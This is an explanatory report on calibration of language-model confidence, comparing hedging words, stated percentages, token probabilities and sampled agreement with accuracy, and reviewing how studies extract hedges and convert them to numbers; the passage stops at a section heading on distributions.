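# Do a language model's probability words match its numeric confidence?

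## The four signals and what it means for them to agree

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models about almost every subject, and some of the answers are wrong. Readers who cannot check an answer have to judge it by how sure it sounds or by other signs of the model's confidence. Statisticians have long studied calibration, which is how well a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. Calibration is harder to study in language models because a single answer comes with several signs of confidence, and these may not match.

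Suppose a user asks for the capital of Myanmar and the model replies, "It is likely Naypyidaw." "Likely" is a probability word, which is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is. Papers also call it a hedge or an epistemic marker. The user then asks how confident the model is, as a percentage, and the model writes 95%, which is the stated number.

The third signal, internal confidence, is commonly estimated in two ways, neither of which relies on what the model writes about itself. One is token probability, the probability the model computes for an answer, such as 0.72 for Naypyidaw and 0.25 for Yangon, the former capital. The other is sampled agreement, the share of replies that give the same answer when the user repeats the question. If eight of ten replies name Naypyidaw, the sampled agreement is 0.8.

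Accuracy, the fourth signal, differs from the others because it can only be expressed as a meaningful percentage over many answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, and Naypyidaw is right. To get a percentage, a researcher could, for instance, collect every answer in which the model wrote "likely" and calculate the share that are correct.

In this made-up case, "likely" and the internal estimates roughly agree, but the 95% is much higher. A user who read only the sentence would be less sure than a user who asked for the number.

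### Token probabilities and self-reports

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With only two candidate tokens, scored 2 and 1, the probabilities are 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 and 0.27. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that token probability is the only confidence signal built into how the model works. Researchers have to elicit or interpret the others.

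A token score is the probability of a piece of text, not directly the probability that the text is true. If a model splits its probability between two spellings of the same city, the score for each spelling understates the model's confidence in the city. The score also depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the prompt in front of them. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

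The model generates the stated 95% the same way it generates any other text. After the word "Confidence:", it computes probabilities for the possible next tokens, including "95". *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state better confidence figures, computes such probabilities explicitly by applying softmax to the scores of the tokens 0 to 100. The probability that the model will write "95" is a different quantity from the 0.72 it gave to Naypyidaw. Nothing in the procedure copies the 0.72 into the stated figure, and the same is true of the word "likely".

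Self-reports can still reflect something inside the model, though how much is disputed. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Otherwise the model may just be imitating the way people talk about themselves. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of such a causal link for confidence, based on the internal activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The information behind a confidence rating formed right after the answer, before the model reached the request for a rating. Transplanting activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the reported confidence. The same activations also explained a good deal of the variation in reported confidence that token probabilities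 did not, so the report seems to be more than a readout of those probabilities.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical. They re-examined experiments in which models had appeared to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. The two results are compatible because an internal state can shape a report without the model inspecting that state in any richer sense. The way a model produces its words and figures doesn't guarantee that they match its internal confidence, so the match has to be measured.

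### Three kinds of agreement

Two signals can agree in order, in level, or with the facts. The table below shows how these differ, using invented figures for 200 answers sorted by the probability word in each. The last column gives each word's conversion value, the number that a conversion table assigns to the word so that researchers can compare it with other numbers.

| Probability word (invented data) | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Mean stated number | Sampled agreement | Conversion value |
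|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 80 | 60 | 75% | 97% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| "Likely" | 80 | 44 | 55% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| "Possible" | 40 | 14 | 35% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All answers | 200 | 118 | 59% | 88.8% | 0.76 | 0.74 |

**Order.** Every signal falls from the top row to the third, so all of them rank the words alike. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value by its rank and compares the ranks. Without ties the formula is

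$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. Here every *d* is 0 and the correlation is 1. If the stated numbers for "likely" and "possible" changed places, the differences would be 0, 1 and 1, and the correlation would drop to 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Three words make a very coarse test. Across the 200 single answers, where stated numbers would vary among answers carrying the same word, the correlation would normally come out lower.

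**Level.** The simplest measure is the average gap, one signal minus the other. The stated numbers average 88.8% and the conversion values 74%, so the model's numbers are almost 15 points higher than its words. Sampled agreement and the conversion values differ by only 0.02 on average, but this is because larger gaps in opposite directions cancel. The conversion value is 0.10 above sampled agreement for "almost certain", 0.05 below it for "likely" and 0.20 below it for "possible".

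Stated and behavioural confidence can agree on average but differ on single questions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average gap of −0.006 between them, but the standard deviation was 0.114, so gaps of 0.1 in either direction were common on single questions. The stated scores had been calibrated (rescaled to fit accuracy), which may partly explain why the average gap was so small.

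**The facts.** A signal is calibrated if answers with confidence 0.45 are correct 45 times in 100. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a signal falls short of that. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence (often ten bins of equal width), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

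With the three words as the groups, the sums are short:

- Stated number: 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.298
- Sampled agreement: 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.17
- Conversion value: 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15

All of them are overconfident, the stated number by far the most.

ECE measures whether confidence is at the right level, while AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether it ranks answers in the right order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

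The invented table has 118 correct and 82 wrong answers, which makes 9,676 possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If each answer is assigned the average value for its word, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 4,864 pairs and ties in 3,148. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (4,864 + 1,574) / 9,676 = 0.67. The stated number, sampled agreement and the conversion value all have this AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers and all three put them in the same order. Their ECEs differ, ranging from 0.15 to 0.30.

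Some researchers prefer AUROC for this reason. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because stated figures are often on the wrong scale and sampled agreement moves in coarse steps. With three repeated answers, for example, agreement can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. However, AUROC doesn't measure whether answers given with "90%" confidence are right 90% of the time.

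### How one kind can hold while another fails

A model that gave 59% confidence to all 200 answers would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 0.6, then uses a simulation to show the effect of ranking answers poorly by confidence. The simulated model was well calibrated, wrong 25% of the time, and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

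Stated numbers often have the opposite problem, with a usable ranking but the wrong level of confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Its AUROC was still 0.79, with an ECE of 0.15. This clustering at the top of the scale, called saturation, also limits the ranking, because answers with the same stated confidence can't be ranked against each other.

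Which signal looks better can therefore depend on the measure. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Confidence inferred from the model's hedging had an ECE of 0.48 and an AUROC of 0.76. A method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers had a much better ECE, 0.26, but a slightly worse AUROC, 0.73. The AUROC figures include refusals to answer, counted as zero confidence, while the ECE figures leave them out, so the two measures cover slightly different sets of answers.

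Probability words have no numeric value, so *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how often a Qwen model's claims were correct with each group of words, but no ECE. The claims were correct 79.9% of the time with "I am confident" or "certainly", 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". Calculating an ECE would require a table that converts words to numbers, and the result would depend on the table. In the invented data, counting "almost certain" as 0.85 instead of 0.95 would lower the words' ECE from 0.15 to 0.11 without changing any answers. There is no single correct value for each word, because people interpret the words differently. In the human studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), estimates for "possible" range from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

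Ranking the words correctly may not help much if the model rarely uses the cautious ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, as they should be (64.0% against 40.2%). But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was only 0.56.

Finally, a model's signals can agree with one another and all be wrong. If a model wrongly writes that the capital of Myanmar is "certainly" Yangon, states 98%, and names Yangon every time, its word, its number and its internal confidence match. Yona and colleagues still value a match between words and internal confidence. They argue that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and they call a mistake made under that condition an honest one. The argument is reasonable, but it gives the phrase a narrower meaning than most readers would, since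 they presumably take it as a comment on the capital of Myanmar.

### What papers mean by "verbal confidence"

In this literature, "verbal", "verbalized" and "linguistic" confidence sometimes refer to probability words, but often to numbers. Kim and Kang's "verbalized confidence" is a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give "I am 80% sure" as their example of confidence stated in words, and count hedging separately, as a behavioural signal. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, uses "verbal confidence" for both a choice among ten named levels and a score from 0 to 100.

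Tao and colleagues separate probability words from numbers, calling hedging "linguistic confidence" and the figures "verbalized numerical confidence". *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 80 models by much the same team, made the same split between "linguistic verbal uncertainty" and "numerical verbal uncertainty". Numbers are studied more often. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 publications on "verbalized uncertainty" and found that 61% of the methods used numerical expressions, while only 19% considered probability words worked naturally into the answer.

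The "verbal confidence" prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is a hybrid that fits neither description well. It lists ten phrases with a numeric range beside each, such as 0.6–0.7 for "Likely" and 0.9–1.0 for "Almost certain", and the model replies with one of the phrases. Because the prompt defines what each phrase means, this is quite different from a model choosing the word "likely" on its own in the middle of a sentence.

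The distinction affects results. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) criticize earlier work for conflating words and scores. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, they gave the small model Qwen3-4B short puzzles about which box an object was in. When the clues did not settle the answer, the model still wrote with certainty ("is" instead of "might") in 14% of cases. When it had to give a score from 1 to 5 on the same puzzles, it chose 5, the top score, in 80%. The comparison covers one model and is a little uneven, because any score below 5 counted as uncertain. Still, a paper that reported only "verbal overconfidence" for this model could have meant either figure. The safest approach is to check the prompt and the scoring to see whether the model had to write a number, had to pick a phrase from a list, or simply answered, with someone else interpreting its hedges.

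## Collecting a model's probability words

Researchers collect a model's probability words by letting it answer freely and recording the hedges it uses, telling it to hedge when it is unsure, or giving it a list of phrases to choose from. The method largely determines how many probability words they get to study and affects what they can conclude from them.

### Free answers, requested hedges and fixed lists

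Free-form answers are closest to what users read, but most of them contain no hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) factual questions and told them only to answer "accurately and concisely". The models hedged 11.1% of their correct answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones. Half of the prompts deliberately left out a key detail. On the complete prompts, the models hedged about 14% of their answers, calculated from the published figures. Asking for concise answers may have discouraged hedging, so a chat app with different standing instructions could produce more.

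Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. With a plain prompt, hardly any answers contained a probability word (5% according to the paper's text, 0% according to its table). When the prompt asked for a certainty level, 71% of answers contained a probability word.

An instruction to hedge therefore solves the shortage, and most researchers rely on a request for uncertainty. In the survey by Ulmer and colleagues, 78% of methods used prompting to get expressions of uncertainty, in words or numbers. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets, once with no instruction about uncertainty and once with each of four instructions to express it. Without an instruction, the models often produced no hedges, even when their repeated answers disagreed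 widely. All four instructions helped about equally, and no wording was best for every model. Testing a model with such an instruction shows whether it can match its words to its confidence when asked, but not how often it would hedge for a user who hasn't asked.

Asking the model to choose from a fixed list of phrases, as the ten-phrase prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* does, constrains the model most. Every answer comes with a phrase, every model uses the same phrases, and nobody has to search the text for them. But a model that picks "unlikely" from the list may never write it in a normal answer, and any phrases it prefers that aren't on the list go unrecorded. Zhou and colleagues used open-ended prompts because they wanted to learn which expressions models produce in the answers users would see.

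Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that even freely chosen hedges may reflect a communication style the model learned in training more than what it knows. This is a reason to run the same questions with and without the instruction, since any difference between the two sets of words must come from the prompt or from chance.

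### From answers to a list of words

Once the answers are in, someone has to find the probability words in them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, describe a full procedure, which they applied to 13 models and 11 datasets. Suppose a model gives this invented answer:

*Naypyidaw is probably the capital of Myanmar. I think it took over from Yangon in 2005, but I could be wrong. It is possible to fly between the two cities. Naypyidaw lies north of Yangon.*

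A program first splits the answer into sentences. A second language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in Liu and Cohan's case) then lists the hedging phrases in each. Its prompt asks only for phrases that would fit a sentence on any topic. "All signs point to" qualifies, while "historical documentation confirms" does not. The invented answer should come out like this:

| Sentence | Hedges | Result |
|---|---|---|
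| Naypyidaw is probably the capital… | "probably" | Counts towards "probably" |
| I think it took over… but I could be wrong. | "I think", "I could be wrong" | Discarded |
| It is possible to fly… | None | Counts as "no hedge" |
| Naypyidaw lies north… | None | Counts as "no hedge" |

The procedure drops sentences with two hedges, such as "I think" and "I could be wrong", because the aim is to assign a confidence level to a single phrase, and nobody can tell how much of the doubt each phrase expresses. The dropped sentences may well be among the least certain. To limit this loss, Liu and Cohan told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence. When they removed that limit for three models, the average number of hedges stayed close to one, between 1.04 and 1.14 on one set of trivia-style questions.

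In the third sentence, "possible" means that flights exist and doesn't express how sure the model is. A useful test is to delete the word and see what changes. The word is a hedge if only the speaker's commitment changes, as with "It is possible that he was born in 1961", but it is part of the claim if the claim about the world changes.

A simple word search can't distinguish hedges from other uses of the same words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) searches for twelve hedges, including "might", "perhaps" and "likely". The search matches whole words, so it doesn't find "may" inside "maybe", and it skips a hedge if a word like "not" or "never" appears among the three words before it. The list leaves out "possible", which avoids counting uses that aren't hedges but also misses those that are. Skipping negated hedges also excludes "not likely", which clearly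 expresses low confidence. However, anyone can inspect and repeat a word search, which is harder with a model's judgment.

Next, the second model merges variants of the same phrase. Liu and Cohan's prompt combines "possible" with "possibly" but keeps "probably" separate from "possibly" because they express different levels of confidence. The prompt isn't entirely consistent, as it also merges "most possibly" with "most likely". Merging can also spread earlier mistakes. If the extractor had wrongly picked up "possible" from the sentence about flights, that sentence would now count towards "possibly", along with the real hedges.

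Researchers then check a sample of the results by hand. Liu and Cohan annotated 300 samples and found a precision of 0.97 (97% of the extracted phrases were real hedges) and a recall of 1.0 (the model missed none). Zhou and colleagues wrote search patterns, checked 100 random results, revised the patterns and repeated this six times until the accuracy was over 90%. They ended up with 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of uncertainty.

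Human checkers can disagree as well. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two raters sorted answers into three levels of expressed certainty. Their agreement was only 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They reread the definitions, scored the answers again and reached 1.0. The second score shows that they had settled on the same rule, but the rule could still be a poor one.

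The last step removes rare phrases. Liu and Cohan kept only those that appeared at least ten times for a given model and task.

### Why "no hedge" needs its own category

Most sentences in free answers are plain, with no words expressing certainty or doubt, so a study that ignores them covers only a minority of cases. Readers also take a plain sentence as a sign of confidence. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty.

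Liu and Cohan therefore treat the absence of a hedge as another phrase with its own average confidence. Without this step, most models ranked their phrases much less consistently across tasks.

*Wrong with Confidence* instead puts plain statements in the middle of its three levels, "qualified", together with answers that use "likely" or "generally". It counts only phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges. Some of the answers it counts as unhedged may therefore contain "likely", but the three levels alone don't show how many.

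Definitions of hedging vary a good deal between studies, so a percentage of "hedged answers" means little without the definition used. "Likely" is a hedge in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, a middle case in *Wrong with Confidence* and an expression of certainty in the word list of Ulmer and colleagues. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason towards the best explanation, also counts "often", "typically" and "approximately" as uncertainty markers. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), a study of answers about human rights, defines hedging as mentioning an opposing point of view. People who reviewed 280 responses for that study found four behaviours that resembled hedging but didn't fit the intended meaning.

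### When models choose words, figures or neither

Ulmer and colleagues looked at what models do when they can choose how to express confidence. They asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R+, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium. Each model answered every question in nine settings, giving 13,500 answers in total. One setting was neutral, and in the other eight the model played a role, such as an employee answering a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen at an audience with a monarch.

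The system prompt told the models to choose between stating their confidence as a percentage, expressing it with hedges or other verbal markers, and not expressing it at all. This gives them much more freedom than a fixed list of phrases, but their hedges aren't quite unprompted, because the prompt mentions hedging as an option.

The choice between words and figures depended on the model and, to a large extent, on the role. In the neutral setting, most models used either words or figures, or expressed no confidence at all. In strict hierarchies, such as the citizen and the monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty and often used words and figures together, despite the instruction to pick one. The questions were identical, so the difference came from the social situation. The human studies that Ulmer and colleagues review similarly found that people hedge more towards those of higher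 status. The choice also varied by subject when the models answered 100 questions from each of several areas of MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. The paper plots these shares without giving exact percentages, so it supports the general pattern better than a precise rate for any model.

To see which words dominate, the team compared how often each marker appeared in the MMLU answers with how often it appeared in news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and books. The rank correlations (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) were between 0.33 and 0.53, so markers that are common in ordinary text also tend to be common in the models' answers. The correlations were weaker for percentages, from 0.06 to 0.47.

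Ulmer and colleagues take this as a sign that models pick up habits from their training text, though they can't confirm that the models trained on these collections. Part of the correlation may also come from the word list, which includes "will", "must", "can" and "should". These words are frequent in almost any English text and often have nothing to do with confidence. The search also converts everything to lower case, so it counts the month of May as the hedge "may".

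Zhou and colleagues found that, across all prompts except the plain one, 20% of answers contained an expression of certainty and 14% contained one of uncertainty. The models they tested are now old, and current ones may not share this preference for certainty. Among newer models, GPT-5 seems to rely on a small set of phrases. In Liu and Cohan's data, its average count per phrase stayed at 524 when the minimum number of uses for including a phrase rose from 10 to 100, so every phrase it used at least 10 times was also used at least 100 times.

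### Where the procedure goes wrong

Accuracy estimates are imprecise for words a model rarely uses. If a model writes "presumably" ten times and is right seven times, its accuracy for the word is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. With 70 correct out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) explain that raising the minimum number of uses per word narrows the margins of error but leaves fewer words to study. They used a minimum of ten and repeated the analysis with 50 and 100.

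The main conclusions held, but the differences between words shrank. The spread in accuracy across words (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) averaged 19.8% with a minimum of ten uses per word and 12.2% with a minimum of 100. So some of the difference in the first analysis was probably noise from rare words, although rare words may also really differ more in accuracy.

Liu and Cohan describe their system prompt as asking for a marker when the model is uncertain, but the prompt they print has no such condition. It tells the model to convey its uncertainty by "precisely hedging your answer" and to provide only the hedged answer. GPT-5 replied to one question, "It was likely Brent", although all 20 repeated answers were consistent with that one. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" about a person's birthplace, although its repeated answers also fully agreed. These hedges may reflect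 the instruction more than any doubt. The models left some sentences unhedged, so they didn't follow the prompt to the letter, but we can't tell from the data which hedges they would have written without the instruction.

In one of Liu and Cohan's examples, GPT-5 wrote, "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae and cytoplankton." The extractor, a second model, recorded "often" as a hedge, but here it describes how frequently the oceans are hostile, and deleting it would change the claim. The internal confidence in the sentence was 0.25, while the average for "often" was 0.89, so the final table would mislead a reader about this answer. A precision of 0.97 leaves room for such errors, which matter most for words with few uses.

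The second model's setup can also greatly affect its ratings of how sure a sentence sounds. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues inserted hedges into 300 answers and compared a model's ratings with human ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.665 with their chosen model and prompt and 0.210 with the setup from an earlier study.

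## Giving each probability word a number

To compare a model's probability words with its other confidence signals, researchers first have to turn the words into numbers. They can take a number for each word from surveys of people or from the model itself. They can also rate the whole sentence instead of each word, or use a distribution instead of a single number.

### Numbers from surveys of people

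Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have asked people what probability they associate with phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled several of these studies into a table that converts 115 phrases to probabilities, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase.

The studies reported their results in different forms, so the team first put them on one scale. A 1967 study gave averages (0.72 for "likely"), which the team used directly. A 1982 study gave the range that contained the middle half of the answers (0.55 to 0.85 for "likely"), and the team took its midpoint, 0.70. Participants in a 2009 study answered on a scale from 1 to 7, which the team rescaled to 0 to 1. The team then averaged the values from these studies and a 2022 meta-analysis. In the finished table, "likely" is 0.655, "very likely" 0.853, "almost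 certain" 0.92 and "possible" 0.464.

Pooling puts some phrases in an unexpected order. "Absolutely certain" (0.92) ranks below "certain" (0.962), and "quite probable" (0.60) ranks below "probable" (0.682), likely because different groups of people rated them. "Certain" has 905 ratings, while "absolutely certain" has only 96, and some phrases have as few as 27. Small differences between phrases in the table therefore don't mean much.

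If an answer contains several phrases, Duan and colleagues average their values, because experiments suggest that listeners do much the same. A sentence with both "likely" and "possible" gets (0.655 + 0.464) / 2 = 0.56. Liu and Cohan's procedure would have discarded that sentence. A few combinations have their own values instead: "I think it's" is 0.63, and "I could be wrong, but I think it's" is 0.53.

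Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used the same meta-analysis to build a table that divides the whole scale into ranges for nine phrases. "Possible" covers values above 0.40 and up to 0.55, "likely" goes up to 0.70, "quite likely" to 0.80, "very likely" to 0.90, and "certain" covers everything above that. This suits their purpose of teaching models which hedge to add at a given confidence level. But the cutoffs are sharp, so a model with 0.70 confidence should write "likely" and one with 0.71 should write "quite likely", although readers wouldn't notice the difference.

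### The model's own reading of a word

A survey table estimates what number readers will take a probability word to mean, but not what number the model itself connects with it. Researchers have tried to find the model's number by asking the model directly and by watching its choices.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked them to rate, in steps of five points, how probable the speaker thought the event was. The sentences used 14 different uncertainty phrases and described events that nobody could check, so that opinions about the events wouldn't interfere.

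The larger models gave answers close to the most common human ones. Seven of the ten matched a randomly chosen person significantly more often than people matched each other, partly because people disagree so much. Someone who always gave the most popular number for each phrase would have matched a random person only 27.6% of the time.

The models did worse once the sentences contained checkable facts. They tended to give the same phrase a higher number when the statement was true than when it was false, even though the question was about the speaker's belief. For the six models closest to people, the average difference was 7 points, and for "possible" it was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect. A model's reading of a word therefore varies with the claim, at least when the model has its own estimate of whether the claim is true. Most of the answers researchers want to study are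 claims of this kind.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models 11 probability words, one at a time and without a surrounding sentence, and asked for a probability from 0 to 100 ten times per word. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did in a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was again for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

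Asking a model for a short explanation usually made its answers more stable, but in several trials OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b stopped interpreting the word and instead estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing. In one trial it rated "almost certain" at 1%. Researchers who build a table by querying a model should read some of the explanations before using the numbers.

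*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from economics to give each word a number without asking the models for one. Seven models chose between two lotteries with the same $100 prize. One gave a stated chance of winning, from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, and the other gave only a word, such as "likely". The word's value is the stated chance at which the model picks each lottery half the time. Suppose a model picks the lottery with the stated chance in 64 of 256 tries when that chance is 45%, and in 192 tries when it is 55%. Half of 256 is 128, which is midway between 64 and 192, so the word's value is 50%.

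For "likely", this method gave a value of 50% for GPT-5-Mini, 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65% for Qwen2.5-32B. The human value used for comparison is 80%, from a table that draws on the survey by Belem and colleagues. All seven models had lower values than humans for both "likely" and "very likely", which has a human value of 90%. Wang, Lin and colleagues still describe the models' values as broadly in line with human ones, and the order of the words is mostly sensible.

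Some of the results are hard to interpret as meanings. "Possible" was worth 4% to GPT-5-Mini, meaning that the model preferred a 5% chance, the lowest on offer, to a "possible" win. For Qwen2.5-7B, "likely" was worth 5% and "unlikely" 20%. The values may be low because the models avoid vague odds, as people often do. That would lower the value of every word, and the method can't separate this effect from the word's meaning. The wording also matters. In an earlier version with longer phrases, Qwen2.5-7B chose a 15% chance over a lottery that was "extremely certain" to pay out.

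Asking a model directly tends to give values above the human ones, while lotteries give values below them. The two studies used different models and different tables of human values, which may account for part of the contrast. Still, the value a model assigns to a probability word clearly depends on the measurement method.

### One "likely", several verdicts

In the example at the start of the report, the model wrote "It is likely Naypyidaw". The answer's token probability was 0.72 and its sampled agreement was 0.80. The table below compares both figures with values for "likely" from the studies above. A gap is negative when the word implies less confidence than the model's internal confidence, and positive when it implies more.

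| Source of the number | Value of "likely" | Gap to sampled agreement (0.80) | Gap to token probability (0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled human surveys, 115 phrases | 0.655 | −0.145 | −0.065 |
| Human ranges, nine phrases (midpoint) | 0.625 | −0.175 | −0.095 |
| Survey of 94 people | 0.80 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Lottery choices of Qwen2.5-32B | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Lottery choices of GPT-5-Mini | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.22 |

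The answer and the internal confidence are the same in every row. With the number from the survey of 94 people, the word matches sampled agreement exactly and is slightly overconfident compared with token probability. With the number from the pooled surveys, it is too cautious by both measures. With GPT-5-Mini's number, the model looks badly underconfident.

The right table depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out whether the words mislead users, the numbers should come from people, ideally people like the users. The numbers the model itself assigns to the words are useful for testing whether it uses them consistently, but they can hide a mismatch with how readers understand the words. A model that assigned 95% to "likely" and used the word whenever it was 95% sure would pass that test, but most readers would take "likely" to mean less than 95% and be left with too much doubt.

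Repeating the calculation with a second table is a sensible precaution where a study allows it. Measures that use only the order of the words, such as rank correlation, change much less between tables, because the tables mostly put the words in the same order, with "very likely" above "likely" and "likely" above "possible".

### Rating the whole sentence

Many sentences express doubt without using a phrase from any list of probability words. A model might write, "My best guess would be Naypyidaw, though the records I know of are patchy." For these sentences, researchers can rate how sure the whole sentence sounds, which the report calls decisiveness.

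The usual rater is another language model. Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the decisiveness of answers and compared 100 of its ratings with their own. The rank correlation was 0.92, far higher than in *MetaFaith*. However, they had trained the model that wrote the answers to use the nine phrases in their table, and they rated its answers with that same table. Sentences with less predictable hedges would be a harder test.

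Tao and colleagues wanted human ratings for a wide variety of sentences, so they built a benchmark in several steps:

1. They took 200 questions from SimpleQA and had GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write ten answers at five levels of confidence. This made 40,000 sentences, from which they drew 10,000.
2. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each sentence from 0 to 100. Each batch of 105 sentences included five that experts had already rated, and the team rejected the whole batch if the worker's ratings of those were far off.
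3. Some workers who passed still gave a score of 100 to outright refusals such as "I can't definitively answer that." The team identified workers who consistently gave refusals a 0, as instructed, and used their ratings to set an acceptable range for each confidence level, one standard deviation either side of the mean.
4. They deleted every rating outside that range and kept the sentences that still had at least three ratings.

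Filtering kept 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, and the benchmark contains 1,622 sentences. These are unevenly distributed, with 988 of moderate confidence and only 64 of high confidence. The filter removes careless ratings, but it also removes those of careful readers who understood a sentence differently, so the benchmark makes people seem to agree more than they do.

Tao and colleagues then trained a small program, the mapper, to predict these ratings. It consists of DistilRoBERTa, a compact language model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and one extra layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on human-rated sentences that were not selected for the benchmark.

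The mapper's mean squared error was 50.68 on the 100-point scale, so it typically missed the human average by about 7 points (the square root of 50.68). GPT-5 with a simple prompt had an error of 183, or about 13.5 points. The prompt that earlier studies had used to rate decisiveness led to larger errors, 278 for GPT-5 (about 17 points) and 385 for GPT-5-mini (about 20 points). The mapper rated the SimpleQA answers in 1.3 seconds on a local machine, while the large models took around ten minutes and cost up to $3.12.

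The comparison favours the mapper, because its training data came from the same crowd of workers and the same filter as the benchmark, and the large models had no such data. A second version of the mapper, trained only on sentences that language models had written and labelled with one of five fixed levels, had an error of 85, still less than half of GPT-5's. A small trained rater therefore seems to be the better tool for this kind of sentence. These results don't show how well it handles sentences on other subjects or several paragraphs of text.

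### A distribution instead of a single value

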